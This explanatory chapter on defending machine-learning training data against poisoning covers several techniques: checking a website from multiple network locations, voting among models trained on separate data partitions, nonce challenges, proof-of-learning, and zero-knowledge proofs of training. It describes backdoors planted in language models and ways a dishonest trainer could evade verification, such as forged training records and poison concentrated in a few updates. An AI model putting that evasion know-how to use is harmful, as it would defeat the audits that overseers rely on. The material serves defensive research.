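Finding no match between sources doesn't establish that they are independent, because a careful attacker leaves none. The developer is better protected if they choose the sources themselves. If the attacker controls 20 of 200 established laboratories and the developer picks five at random, the chance that all five belong to the attacker is about six in a million. If a supplier recommends the five, that chance could be close to 100%. Random selection doesn't help, however, if all 200 laboratories use the same brand of instrument, because an attacker who tampers with the instrument's software can falsify the data from any five.

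### Checking a website from several places

Certificate authorities now routinely use this kind of redundancy. When somebody requests a certificate for the water company's website, the authority has to confirm that the applicant controls the domain. One method is to give the applicant a random value to put on the website, then fetch the page.

The weak point is the request's route. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and they don't sign these announcements. An attacker who runs a network can announce a false route to the company's server. The authority's request then reaches the attacker's server, which returns the right value, and the attacker receives a genuine certificate for the company's domain. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues report in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that the first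 real attacks of this kind came to light in 2022, when thieves used them to steal millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

A false route often spreads to only part of the internet, so a request from another continent may still reach the real server. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, decided to make authorities check from several places. All 22 authorities that voted on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) supported it. The details are in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*:

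- An authority must use at least four remote locations besides its main one, and at least five from 15 December 2026.
- With two to five remote locations, one may fail to confirm the result. With six or more, two may fail.
- The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that confirm the result must lie in the territories of at least two regional internet registries, the bodies that allocate internet addresses.
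- The locations may not share cached answers from the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into addresses. Otherwise an attacker who corrupted one answer could mislead them all.

Cimaszewski and colleagues simulated attacks on about a million domains that used Let's Encrypt, the largest authority for website certificates. They measured resilience, the share of the internet's networks from which an attacker could not obtain a certificate by announcing a false route of the same length as the real one. The median domain's resilience was 76% when Let's Encrypt checked from one location and 88% when it checked from the several locations it used at the time. Adding two locations at different cloud providers would have raised this to over 97%, or to over 99% if every location also had to confirm.

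More locations don't always make the check harder to fool. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, announced that it would use six remote locations from 1 December 2026. The rules require at least four locations to confirm, whether five or six are used, so an attacker can choose any four of the six to deceive. If DigiCert accepts the minimum of four, the sixth location helps honest applicants when a network fails but adds no obstacle for the attacker.

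The members also had to settle what makes two locations independent. In March 2026, Bonjean asked in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* whether the regional rule refers to a computer's physical location or to the registry that allocated its address. Others replied that physical location matters because it predicts the route of internet traffic much better than the registry does. Birge-Lee, who worked on the study of Let's Encrypt, added that a single cloud provider's data centres are diverse enough if they are far apart.

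Comparing results from several data centres is a good defence against false routes, but an intruder at the cloud provider that runs them might falsify all the results. Sources or channels are independent only with respect to a particular attack, and the study assumes that the authority and all its locations are trustworthy.

Some attacks look the same from every location. A network can announce a route to a smaller, more specific block of addresses. Other networks prefer the more specific route, and the announcement usually spreads across the whole internet. Network operators have other defences against this, including monitoring and signed records of who may announce which addresses. The check also can't detect an attacker who has broken into the company's web server or bought its lapsed domain, because the attacker then controls the website itself.

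A developer can download a dataset from several places and compare the hashes. A mismatch may reveal a false route or a server that gives different visitors different files. If the publisher poisoned the dataset, every download will match, so the comparison won't detect the poisoning.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

Many documents have no counterpart the developer could compare them with. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) compares the trained models instead.

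1. A hash function assigns each training item to one of $k$ partitions.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each partition.
3. When a new input arrives, every model classifies it, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one training item changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 34 vote for "truck", 12 for "car" and 4 for other classes. Each vote that the attacker moves from "truck" to "car" narrows the gap by two, so after 11 changes the vote is tied at 23 each. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two answers, the result is safe against any

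$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or removals, or one fewer if the tie-breaking rule favours the second answer. Replacing an item counts as two changes. The guarantee assumes the worst about poisoned items, namely that a single one gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. It also covers backdoors whose trigger appears only when the model is in use, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains.

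The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training.

| Partitions | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that cannot spoil a correct answer, for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
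| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since over half of the answers are wrong anyway |

The results are much better when the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels. All the models can then learn from every image, though each uses the labels from only one partition. With 250 partitions, accuracy was 90.3%, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 124 altered labels. A curator who hashed the images on arrival but bought the labels from strangers could use this version.

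Protecting a language model from 250 poisoned documents would be far harder, because the guarantee requires a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models that all agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those among 500 models would leave 520 million each, enough at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter for 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

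*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also criticizes the whole family of methods because they can require thousands of models and thousands of times as much data as a single model. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each item to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, there may not be much more to gain, because partition aggregation with a sufficiently data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of that limit.

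### One vote per supplier

Assigning documents to partitions by hash is a poor defence against a corrupt supplier. If supplier D plants 250 poisoned documents and the hash spreads them over 50 partitions, each partition receives about five. The guarantee then no longer applies, although the attack may still fail.

The developer could instead train one model on each supplier's documents and take a majority vote of their outputs. D's poison then affects one vote, whether D plants 250 documents or 200,000. With five suppliers, a 5–0 vote is safe against two corrupt suppliers, a 4–1 vote against one, and a 3–2 vote against none.

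Partitioning by supplier works only if the developer knows which supplier each document came from. An attacker who can forge signatures through the suppliers' shared login provider can plant documents under several names and control several votes, as can somebody who owns three of the five companies. Suppliers also specialise. If only one supplier sells medical texts, the four models trained without them will outvote the fifth on medical questions. Partitioning is therefore most useful when the suppliers provide similar data, for instance when five companies label similar pictures.

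### Voting on sentences

Votes are harder to count when models write answers than when they sort pictures into ten classes. Two models can give the same advice in different words, and a change in one token affects every token after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two guarantees. *Stability* means that poisoning can't change the output, and *validity* means that it can't produce a particular harmful output.

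Suppose 20 models are completing a sentence about the tap water. Eleven vote for "18", nine for "17" and none for "4". The answer is barely stable, because switching one vote from "18" to "17" produces a tie. But an attacker who wants "4" must take at least seven votes, some from each of the other answers, to tie for first. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this minimum for any chosen token, and they extend it to phrases and conversations.

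Ghitu and Wicker could certify the validity of an AI agent's calls to outside tools, such as a command to transfer money, against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. In practical tests, voting among the models reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But every answer requires running all the models, and Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that the delay remains unsolved. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the system faster but weakens the guarantee.

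Their guarantees cover the data used after pretraining. If a developer fine-tunes all 20 models from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model can change all 20 votes at once.

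## Testing suppliers and trainers with unpredictable challenges

When 20 models share a pretrained model, a vote among them can't expose a dishonest trainer of that shared model. However, the developer can ask the trainer and the suppliers questions that nobody could have prepared for. A correct answer proves different things depending on the question, but no answer alone proves where the data came from.

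| What the verifier asks for | What a correct answer proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A message that contains a fresh random number | Somebody wrote the message after the verifier chose the number | Who wrote it |
| The number, signed with supplier D's key | Somebody who can use D's key is there now | Whether that person is D or a thief |
| Documents from random positions in a dataset | The other party can obtain those documents now | Where they came from |
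| A sensor's reaction to a sudden physical change | A working sensor noticed the change | Whether the sensor is measuring tap water or bottled water |
| A random part of a training run, for recomputation | The recorded data produces the recorded result | Whether the data is genuine |

### Fresh numbers and relayed answers

The random number, or nonce, must be long enough that it is very unlikely to repeat. If the developer uses six-digit numbers and an attacker has recorded D's answers to 10,000 of them, there is a 1% chance that the attacker can already answer the next challenge. With 128 random bits, that chance is negligible. The number must also be unpredictable, because otherwise an attacker with an hour's access to D's machine could have it sign next year's challenges in advance.

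Besides the number, D's signed answer should state its purpose, the data it concerns and who asked. If D signed only the number, an attacker could send D the hash of a poisoned dataset, call it a random challenge, and later present D's answer as a signature on the dataset. Oda (2026), in *Attestream*, does something similar for companies that sell continuous streams of training data. For each delivery, the buyer signs a record with both parties' names, the hash of the delivered file and a nonce, and the seller signs the transaction that registers it. Neither can later deny the delivery, and nobody can reuse an old record. Oda assumes nobody has stolen the keys. Buyers also report the models they train on the data, but the system doesn't check whether those reports are true.

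In a *relay attack*, the attacker passes the challenge to somebody who can answer it. A company that pretends to be D can pose as an ordinary customer of the real D, forward the developer's number and return D's signature. If D's answer names the customer who asked, the developer will see the wrong name and reject the answer.

Naming the customer doesn't help if the person with the answer is an accomplice. Company F could claim to store all of D's original documents but fetch from a partner only the ones the developer asks for. Timing the response can limit how far away the partner is. No signal travels faster than light, so if an answer arrives $t$ seconds after the challenge, whoever produced it was at most $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. An answer within a millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres, which rules out a partner on another continent but not one nearby.

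### How many stored documents to check

Suppose a developer recorded a dataset's Merkle root in March, left the files on a hosting site, and wants to know in December whether they are all still there. The developer can request documents from random positions, each with an inclusion proof, instead of downloading everything. The site can't predict which positions will be chosen, so it can't keep only those documents.

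Let $f$ be the fraction of documents that the site has lost or changed. A randomly chosen document is intact with probability $1-f$, and $m$ independently chosen ones are all intact with probability $(1-f)^m$. The developer therefore finds at least one bad document with probability

$$P = 1-(1-f)^m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

To have a 99% chance of detecting the loss of 1% of the documents, the developer has to check about 460 of them, whether there are a million or a billion.

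Ateniese, Burns and colleagues gave the same figure in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007) and showed how to check many pieces of a file without downloading them.

1. The owner divides the file into blocks and computes a tag for each block with a secret key.
2. The owner uploads the blocks and tags and keeps only the key.
3. For each check, the owner sends a challenge that selects random blocks and gives each a random multiplier.
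4. The site combines the selected blocks into one short value and their tags into another, and returns both.
5. The owner uses the key to check that the two values match.

The answer is the same length for 460 blocks as for one. In *PORs*, also from 2007, Juels and Kaliski dealt with losses too small for sampling to find. The owner encrypts the file and hides random blocks, called *sentinels*, among the real ones. The site can't tell which blocks are sentinels, so if it deletes much of the file, it will probably delete some of them. The owner can detect this by asking for a few sentinels at a time. The file also includes an error-correcting code, extra data from which the owner can rebuild small missing parts. Each check uses up some sentinels, so the owner can run only a limited number of checks.

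An error-correcting code can restore lost documents, but it doesn't help a developer find poisoned ones. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, the developer has to check about 12,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 18,000 to have a 99% chance. These figures assume that the check recognises a poisoned document, which comparing hashes won't do if the 250 were already in the dataset in March.

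If human reviewers read the sample instead and recognise a poisoned document one time in ten, the required sample rises to about 180,000 documents. No sample is large enough if reviewers cannot tell poisoned documents from clean ones.

### Switching a sensor off at random

A verifier can test a sensor by changing the physical conditions and checking whether the reading changes to match, since a sensor can't sign a nonce on behalf of the thing it measures. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2015) developed this idea in *PyCRA* for *active sensors*, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. Examples include radar and the magnetic sensors that measure how fast a car's wheels are turning. A nearby attacker can fool such a sensor by sending it a false return signal.

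PyCRA briefly switches off the sensor's own signal at random times. If nobody is interfering, the sensor should then receive only noise. An attacker can't know when the next silence will begin and needs a little time to notice it and stop transmitting. If the sensor still receives a signal during that time, PyCRA raises an alarm.

The defence therefore depends on the sensor being quick enough to catch the attacker's delay. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) exploited this in *Sampling Race*. A digital sensor takes samples at intervals, so an attacker who samples faster can notice the silence and stop before the sensor's next reading. They added PyCRA's test to a medical device that counts drops in an infusion, then bypassed the test completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. A faster sensor would catch this attacker, unless the attacker also bought faster equipment.

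For car radar, Kapoor, Vora and Kang proposed in 2018 to vary the direction of the signal at random as well, and to ignore returns from directions that fail the test. This makes an attack harder, but it still assumes that the attacker is an outsider transmitting at an uncompromised sensor. In a provenance dispute, the suspect often owns the sensor and can replace its output.

A developer can test a supplier that claims to have a lead meter by sending it a sealed vial of water whose lead content only the developer knows. A supplier that has no meter and invents its figures will almost certainly fail. But the dishonest water company has a working meter, so it can measure the vial correctly and still falsely report 4 for the kitchen tap. If someone the developer trusts fills the vial at the tap, the company can't tell which result to falsify, but the developer is then relying on that person's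 sample.

### Repeating part of a training run

Training is a long series of *updates*. In each one, the program takes a batch of documents and slightly changes the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the model predicts the batch better. Somebody who has the weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the update and check whether the result matches the trainer's record.

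Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure.

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which items went into each batch.
2. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one and repeats the updates between them.
3. The verifier compares the resulting weights $W'$ with the recorded weights $W$, and accepts the record if the distance between them is below a tolerance, $d(W, W') < \delta$.

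The tolerance is necessary because graphics processors introduce small differences between runs. Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle who owns a model. They argued that a thief who had only the finished weights would have to do at least as much work to fake a training record as to train the model. To limit the verifier's work, they suggested checking only the largest updates, because they expected faked records to contain unusually large ones.

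Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported a way to forge valid-looking training records with much less computation than training requires. In the more practical version of the attack, the forger invents a series of checkpoints, each very close to the last, and alters the training items so that they barely move the weights. Whenever a verifier repeats an update, the result is then within the tolerance.

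Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included most of the original team, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack worked only with a generous tolerance. In one experiment, the tolerance let the weights differ by 10% after 100 updates. The verifier chooses these settings and can prevent the attack by comparing checkpoints more often. But the group also presented its own attacks, which worked under many settings and needed even less computation. It showed that a forger who knows how the verifier selects updates can steer the checks towards valid ones. Selecting updates at random prevents this, but the forger can still exploit the tolerance. The group concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how training behaves.

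### Checking the trainer's choice of data

A trainer that lies about its data is a harder opponent than a thief, because it has already paid for the training run and has every checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a trainer that used one dataset and declares another. The trainer gives the verifier the declared data, the code and the checkpoints, which the verifier must keep secret.

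Their method prevents the trainer from designing data to fit a chosen result. Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, and a program generates both from a starting number called a *seed*. Choi and colleagues require the trainer to compute the seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1,\dots,d_a$ are the documents, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number that lets the trainer run several experiments. If the trainer changes one character of one document, the starting weights and the order of the whole dataset change. A forger therefore can't adjust a document to suit a particular checkpoint without also changing the checkpoints.

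The verifier then tests whether the model has recently seen the documents it is supposed to have seen. A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and this effect fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the *loss* is a measure of how badly the model with weights $W$ predicts a text. If document $d$ was in the seventh segment of the run, $M$ should jump at the seventh checkpoint. The test exposed records that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, and records with invented checkpoints in between. It needed only 1% of the documents, and the new checks together cost about 1.3% as much as training.

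In the main experiments, the team trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint after every thousand. They also found the memorisation effect in larger models, with up to a billion parameters, where it was stronger.

The memorisation test can't find undeclared documents, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Retraining a segment can reveal them, since extra data leads to different weights. In the experiments, this exposed an extra 5% of computer code in a single segment. But retraining each of the 18 segments takes nearly 6% of the original run's computation, and a trainer who hides a few documents in one of them will usually escape detection. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts.

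A verifier with a larger budget can repeat the entire run. In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, a suspicious auditor does this and stores the weights in a Merkle tree. If the final weights differ from the trainer's, the two compare records at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. They can find the disputed update among 18,000 in about 15 comparisons. The method controls the small differences between graphics processors that would otherwise cause false alarms, but the auditor needs about as much computing power as the trainer.

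### A random check after every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the trainer's own machine repeat the randomly chosen updates during training. A recording program runs beside the training program and does the following for each update.

1. It records a hash of the batch and short summaries of the weights and the optimizer state, the running totals that the training method carries from one update to the next.
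2. The training program performs the update, and the recorder adds summaries of the result.
3. The recorder hashes these entries with the previous record, the verifier's nonce and secret material, and uses the hash to decide whether to check the update.
4. If the update is chosen, which happens 1% of the time, the recorder restores the earlier weights, repeats the update and compares the results.
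5. It signs the record and moves to a new signing key.

The trainer must commit to the result before learning whether the update will be checked. The trainer can't retry until the draw is favourable, because the verifier allows one run per nonce and treats an abandoned run as a failure. The verifier can later check the chain of records on an ordinary processor.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, which they trained on two processors, recording made the run take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They report that the system is nearly certain to detect data that has been added, removed or substituted in the amounts needed for an effective poisoning attack.

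However, they spread those attacks evenly over the run. If the trainer cheats in $k$ updates, the chance that the recorder repeats at least one of them is $1-0.99^k$. With 250 undeclared documents in 250 different updates, the chance is 92%. If the trainer puts all 250 in ten updates, it falls to about 10%, and the recorder would have to repeat 37% of all updates to reach 99%. A backdoor may be harder to plant in so few updates, but the trainer can experiment in private before the official run.

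A more serious weakness is that the recorder runs on a machine the trainer controls. The security proof assumes a cryptographically secure link to the recorder, but the fast version that Liu and Sharma measured hides the recorder's secrets in deliberately obscure code, a technique called *white-box cryptography*. They assume that the trainer can't extract this code, imitate it or change it unnoticed, which is a strong assumption when the trainer controls the machine. The paper cites a 2002 white-box design for the AES cipher as its model, and Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi broke that design in 2004. A trainer who extracts the signing secret from the recorder can write a perfect record of a run that never took place.

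The record can still be useful when the trainer is honest but the data is suspect. It contains hashes of short stretches of the training text. If somebody discovers a poisoned document a year later, the developer can search these hashes to find out whether the model trained on it.

### Proving training without revealing the data

Choi and colleagues' verifier has to see the data and the weights, which many companies would refuse to share. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can publish a hash-like commitment to the dataset and prove that the model came from it without revealing either. The verifier doesn't need to trust the trainer's machine, because a false calculation has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training neural networks.

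The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per update for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 updates in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take more than six months, and GPT-2 is the larger network. Researchers have since looked for something quicker to prove.

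Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove every update but train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They report that proving each update takes 17 to 31 seconds, so proving a thousand updates one after another would take about five to nine hours. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. The system also proves that each batch came from the committed dataset.

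*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) skips the updates and links the finished model to a dataset whose description an authority has signed. Producing a proof takes less than a second, but it gives only a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its present state without exposure to the approved data. A hospital might find this useful, but it doesn't rule out that the model was also trained on 250 other documents.

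In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer can't tune the model to them. The main parts of the calculation took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The proof doesn't cover the training data, and an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it in the test.

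*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes combining proofs with random challenges for the largest models. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and the procedure. During training, its machines publish Merkle roots of their intermediate results. An auditor later picks random steps and random entries within them, and the trainer proves that those entries are correct. The same sampling formula applies here, so if the auditor checks 4,605 entries, the probability of missing an error that affects 1% of all entries is about $10^{-20}$.

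That figure is much less reassuring when the amount of poison is small. If a run has a million steps and the trainer adds undeclared documents in 250 of them, the auditor again has to check about 18,000 steps to have a 99% chance of including at least one of the 250.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could publish consistent hashes for a calculation that never happened. They therefore want the auditor to attach a device to the trainer's network that records traffic between machines. They estimate an extra training cost of 2–10%, far below an earlier estimate of 500,000 times the cost of training, but nobody has built the complete system. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen open problems, including how to prove the weight-changing half of an update at a useful scale.

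| System | Cost of producing the evidence | Who or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more training time | The recording program on the trainer's machine |
| Akgül and colleagues | 17–31 seconds per adapter update | Whoever vouches for the committed dataset |
| Namazi and colleagues | Under a second per proof | The authority that signed the dataset |
| Liang and colleagues | 41–131 seconds for the parts measured | The auditor who chooses the tests and reports the result |
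| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 2–10% more training cost, by estimate | The auditor's device on the network |

All five also rely on standard cryptography. None requires the verifier to trust the trainer's claims, although Liu and Sharma come close by leaving the recorder with the trainer.

Others who study how to verify AI training are more cautious about these proofs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proofs of training as still needing research and development. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating randomly chosen calculations on isolated machines, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs only if they mature. For a developer who needs an answer this year, repeating part of the run on a neutral machine is probably better, if the trainer allows the data to be sent there.

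### Correct answers about invented data

Suppose an attacker controls all five suppliers and has written a million documents that report 4 micrograms of lead per litre in the kitchen tap water, which actually contained 18. The developer sends each supplier a fresh number, and each signs it. The developer then asks for 18,000 documents from random positions, and the suppliers return every one with a valid inclusion proof because they have all the documents. They also return correct readings for the sealed vials. An honest trainer then trains a model on the documents and proves every update in zero knowledge. The suppliers and trainer have answered every challenge correctly, but the documents still give the wrong lead level.

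Proofs of training can't establish where the data came from, because they start from a dataset that someone has already fixed. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes them as proofs that a model is trained correctly "on a committed dataset". Anybody can commit to a dataset of invented documents. Akgül and colleagues call verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

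The developer could instead question the five suppliers separately about details that aren't in the documents, such as who else was in the kitchen on 3 March. This might expose five bribed employees who had agreed only on the figure. It is much less likely to expose one person who answers for all five, since that person can invent a detail for the first supplier and repeat it for the others. A short deadline makes this harder for a human, but a language model could keep the answers consistent.

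If the attacker also controls every channel, including the company that trains the model, random checks can still hold that company to the dataset it committed to. The auditor has to check enough training steps and choose them unpredictably, and the recorder or network device must be sound. If the attacker controls the recorder or device as well, the company can train on one dataset and produce a flawless record for another.

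## Deciding what to do with data whose sources may all be compromised

Suppose the login provider that all five suppliers use to upload their files announces in October that an intruder has had access to its systems since some time after 2 May. The developer downloaded the million documents on 20 May. The intruder could have replaced any of them and signed the replacements, or altered the originals before an honest employee signed them. Checking the signatures again would not reveal these changes, and if the attacker controls everything the developer can see, no other test of the files would reveal them either.

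The developer still has five options. It makes sense to try them in this order, because the first takes little effort and can save a whole collection at once, while the last saves none of the data.

| Option | What the developer can rescue | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Find a new trust anchor | Every document the anchor covers | Whether the source told the truth |
| Collect a small sample | Conclusions about things the developer can measure | Rare poisoned documents |
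| Keep what the developer can check alone | Proofs and well-tested programs | Why the supplier chose these items, and what else they teach a model |
| Restrict the use of the rest | Part of its value | How a model trained on it will behave |
| Reject it | Nothing | Whether the replacement is any better |

### An anchor the attacker did not expect

An attacker who has prepared for questions will have started with the obvious channels, such as the suppliers' email addresses and the phone numbers on their websites. The developer should therefore use a channel the attacker had no reason to prepare for, such as a phone number on a paper invoice from 2023, an unannounced visit to D's office, or a backup disk that D unplugged in April.

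Choosing at random how to reach the suppliers or their old records helps, as it does when choosing laboratories. If the attacker has compromised 10 of the 40 ways to reach them, three different ways chosen at random will all be compromised only about 1.2% of the time. But the random choice gives no protection if the developer arranges the visit by company email and the attacker reads it.

If D's backup disk holds a Merkle root from April, one visit can confirm up to 200,000 documents. This would confirm only that D had the documents in April, not that they were true.

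### A short list of answers, one of them right

If the developer finds no anchor, they can gather a little data first-hand, for instance by testing some taps. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) worked out how far a small trusted sample can help with a large untrusted dataset. They assume that a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is honest, drawn independently from whatever the developer wants to learn about. The rest can be anything, including data that an attacker designed to mislead.

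If $\alpha$, the fraction of the data that is honest, is one half or less, no method can always find the right answer. The attacker can supply a copy of the honest data shifted by a large amount, and nothing in the data shows which is the copy. A learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, which is called *list-decodable learning*. This works because attacker data that resembles the honest data can't move the answer far, and the learner can separate other attacker data into its own cluster.

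Suppose one fifth of the readings from a district are honest and the readings form five clusters, around 4, 9, 18, 30 and 45 micrograms of lead per litre. The learner returns those five averages. This doesn't require knowing who sent each reading, which is useful when an intruder could sign as any supplier.

The developer then chooses from the list using a few measurements they make themselves. Charikar and colleagues call this the *semi-verified* model. The number of verified items needed to choose among $m$ candidates grows only with $\log m$. If the developer tests ten randomly chosen taps and the average is 17, the answer is the cluster around 18.

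The answers on the list can be rough. For an average, the error is at most about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the honest data and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data that is honest. That is 2.2 times the spread when one fifth of the data is honest, and ten times when one hundredth is. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), which looks for more precise lists, notes that using trusted data to choose from a rough list still gives a rough answer.

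### When the honest share is zero

All of this fails if none of the data is honest. One of the arguments in the paper makes it easy to see why. Suppose a learner could solve a problem with $k$ verified items. Without any verified items, it can pick $k$ items at random from the untrusted data, pretend that they are verified, write down the answer and repeat. All $k$ are honest with a probability of about $\alpha^k$, so roughly

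$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^k$$

attempts should produce at least one good answer. With $\alpha = 1/5$ and $k = 3$, that is 125 attempts. With $\alpha = 0$, every attempt fails, and the list can grow forever without containing an answer that rests on honest data.

The developer's ten measurements are still useful. If they fit none of the five candidates, that is a strong sign that something is wrong with the whole dataset. But in that case, the million documents add nothing to the ten good measurements. Charikar and colleagues state that untrusted data can't reduce the need for verified data without some assumption about the untrusted data.

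The theory also barely applies to backdoors. It covers problems such as estimating averages, where the quantity to be minimised is convex (any local minimum is also the global minimum), but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Besides, 250 documents that pair a trigger phrase with gibberish hardly change any average.

### Testing each supplier by its effect on the model

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) wrote that organisations mostly use provenance records to find out who was responsible after a poisoned model has done damage. The researchers proposed using the records before training instead.

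1. Group the data by something the records show, such as the sensor, the user account or the firmware version.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both models on a small set of trusted data.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, discard the group. Then test the next one.

An attacker who has broken into a sensor can poison everything it sends, so the effect of a whole group is much easier to notice than that of a single item. The method also needs only one comparison per group, or five for the five suppliers.

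Baracaldo and colleagues tried this in a simulation with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, where 200 of the 1,000 training items were poisoned. The method needed at least 120 trusted items to do better than no defence. With 280, the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on only the honest data. An older method that tests items individually did poorly even with more trusted data. On a second task, telling handwritten zeros from fours, 90 trusted items were enough for a large improvement.

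Another version of the method is designed for developers with no trusted data. It splits every group at random into a training half and an evaluation half. When it tests a supplier, it removes that supplier's items from both halves, so that they can't count in the supplier's favour. In a small simulation with 200 honest items and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison from the training half alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned items in the evaluation half favoured the poisoned model. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%, which exposed the source.

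That simulation is the paper's only test of the untrusted version. It also assumes that some sources are honest, that the dishonest ones don't work together, and that nobody can forge the records. Suppose A, B, C and E all report 4 micrograms and only D truthfully reports 18. A model trained without D agrees better with the other four, so the method excludes the one honest supplier. If all five report 4, the method doesn't exclude any of them.

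Even with a trusted set, the defence stopped helping in one experiment once half of the devices were compromised. For such cases, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting with only the trusted data and adding one source at a time, checking whether each one makes the model worse. They had not tried this, but it's probably the better choice for a developer who suspects most of the suppliers, because the first model in the comparison is no longer poisoned. Neither version is likely to find a backdoor, because both test for a loss of accuracy, and a backdoor doesn't have to cause one.

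### Proofs and programs the developer can check alone

For a few kinds of data, it doesn't matter who made them. One example is a machine-checked proof, which is a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A program called a proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. An attacker can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, because a false theorem has no valid proof.

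The developer still has to get the checker from somewhere other than the suspected supplier and confirm that the file adds no axioms. They also have to read what the theorem states, because an attacker can give a trivial statement an impressive name.

Computer programs are harder to check. The developer can run them on an isolated machine against tests, but the tests have to be independent of the supplier, who could write tests that avoid the cases where the program misbehaves. Even good independent tests can miss such cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs. If it misbehaves on exactly one of them, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it.

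A correct item can still be bad training data. For example, a proof checker ignores comments and the choice of variable names, so an attacker can write anything there. The developer should automatically remove the comments and rename the variables. They could also keep only the theorems and have a trusted program find new proofs. That removes the attacker's wording, but not their choice of theorems.

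### Traits that pass through unrelated data

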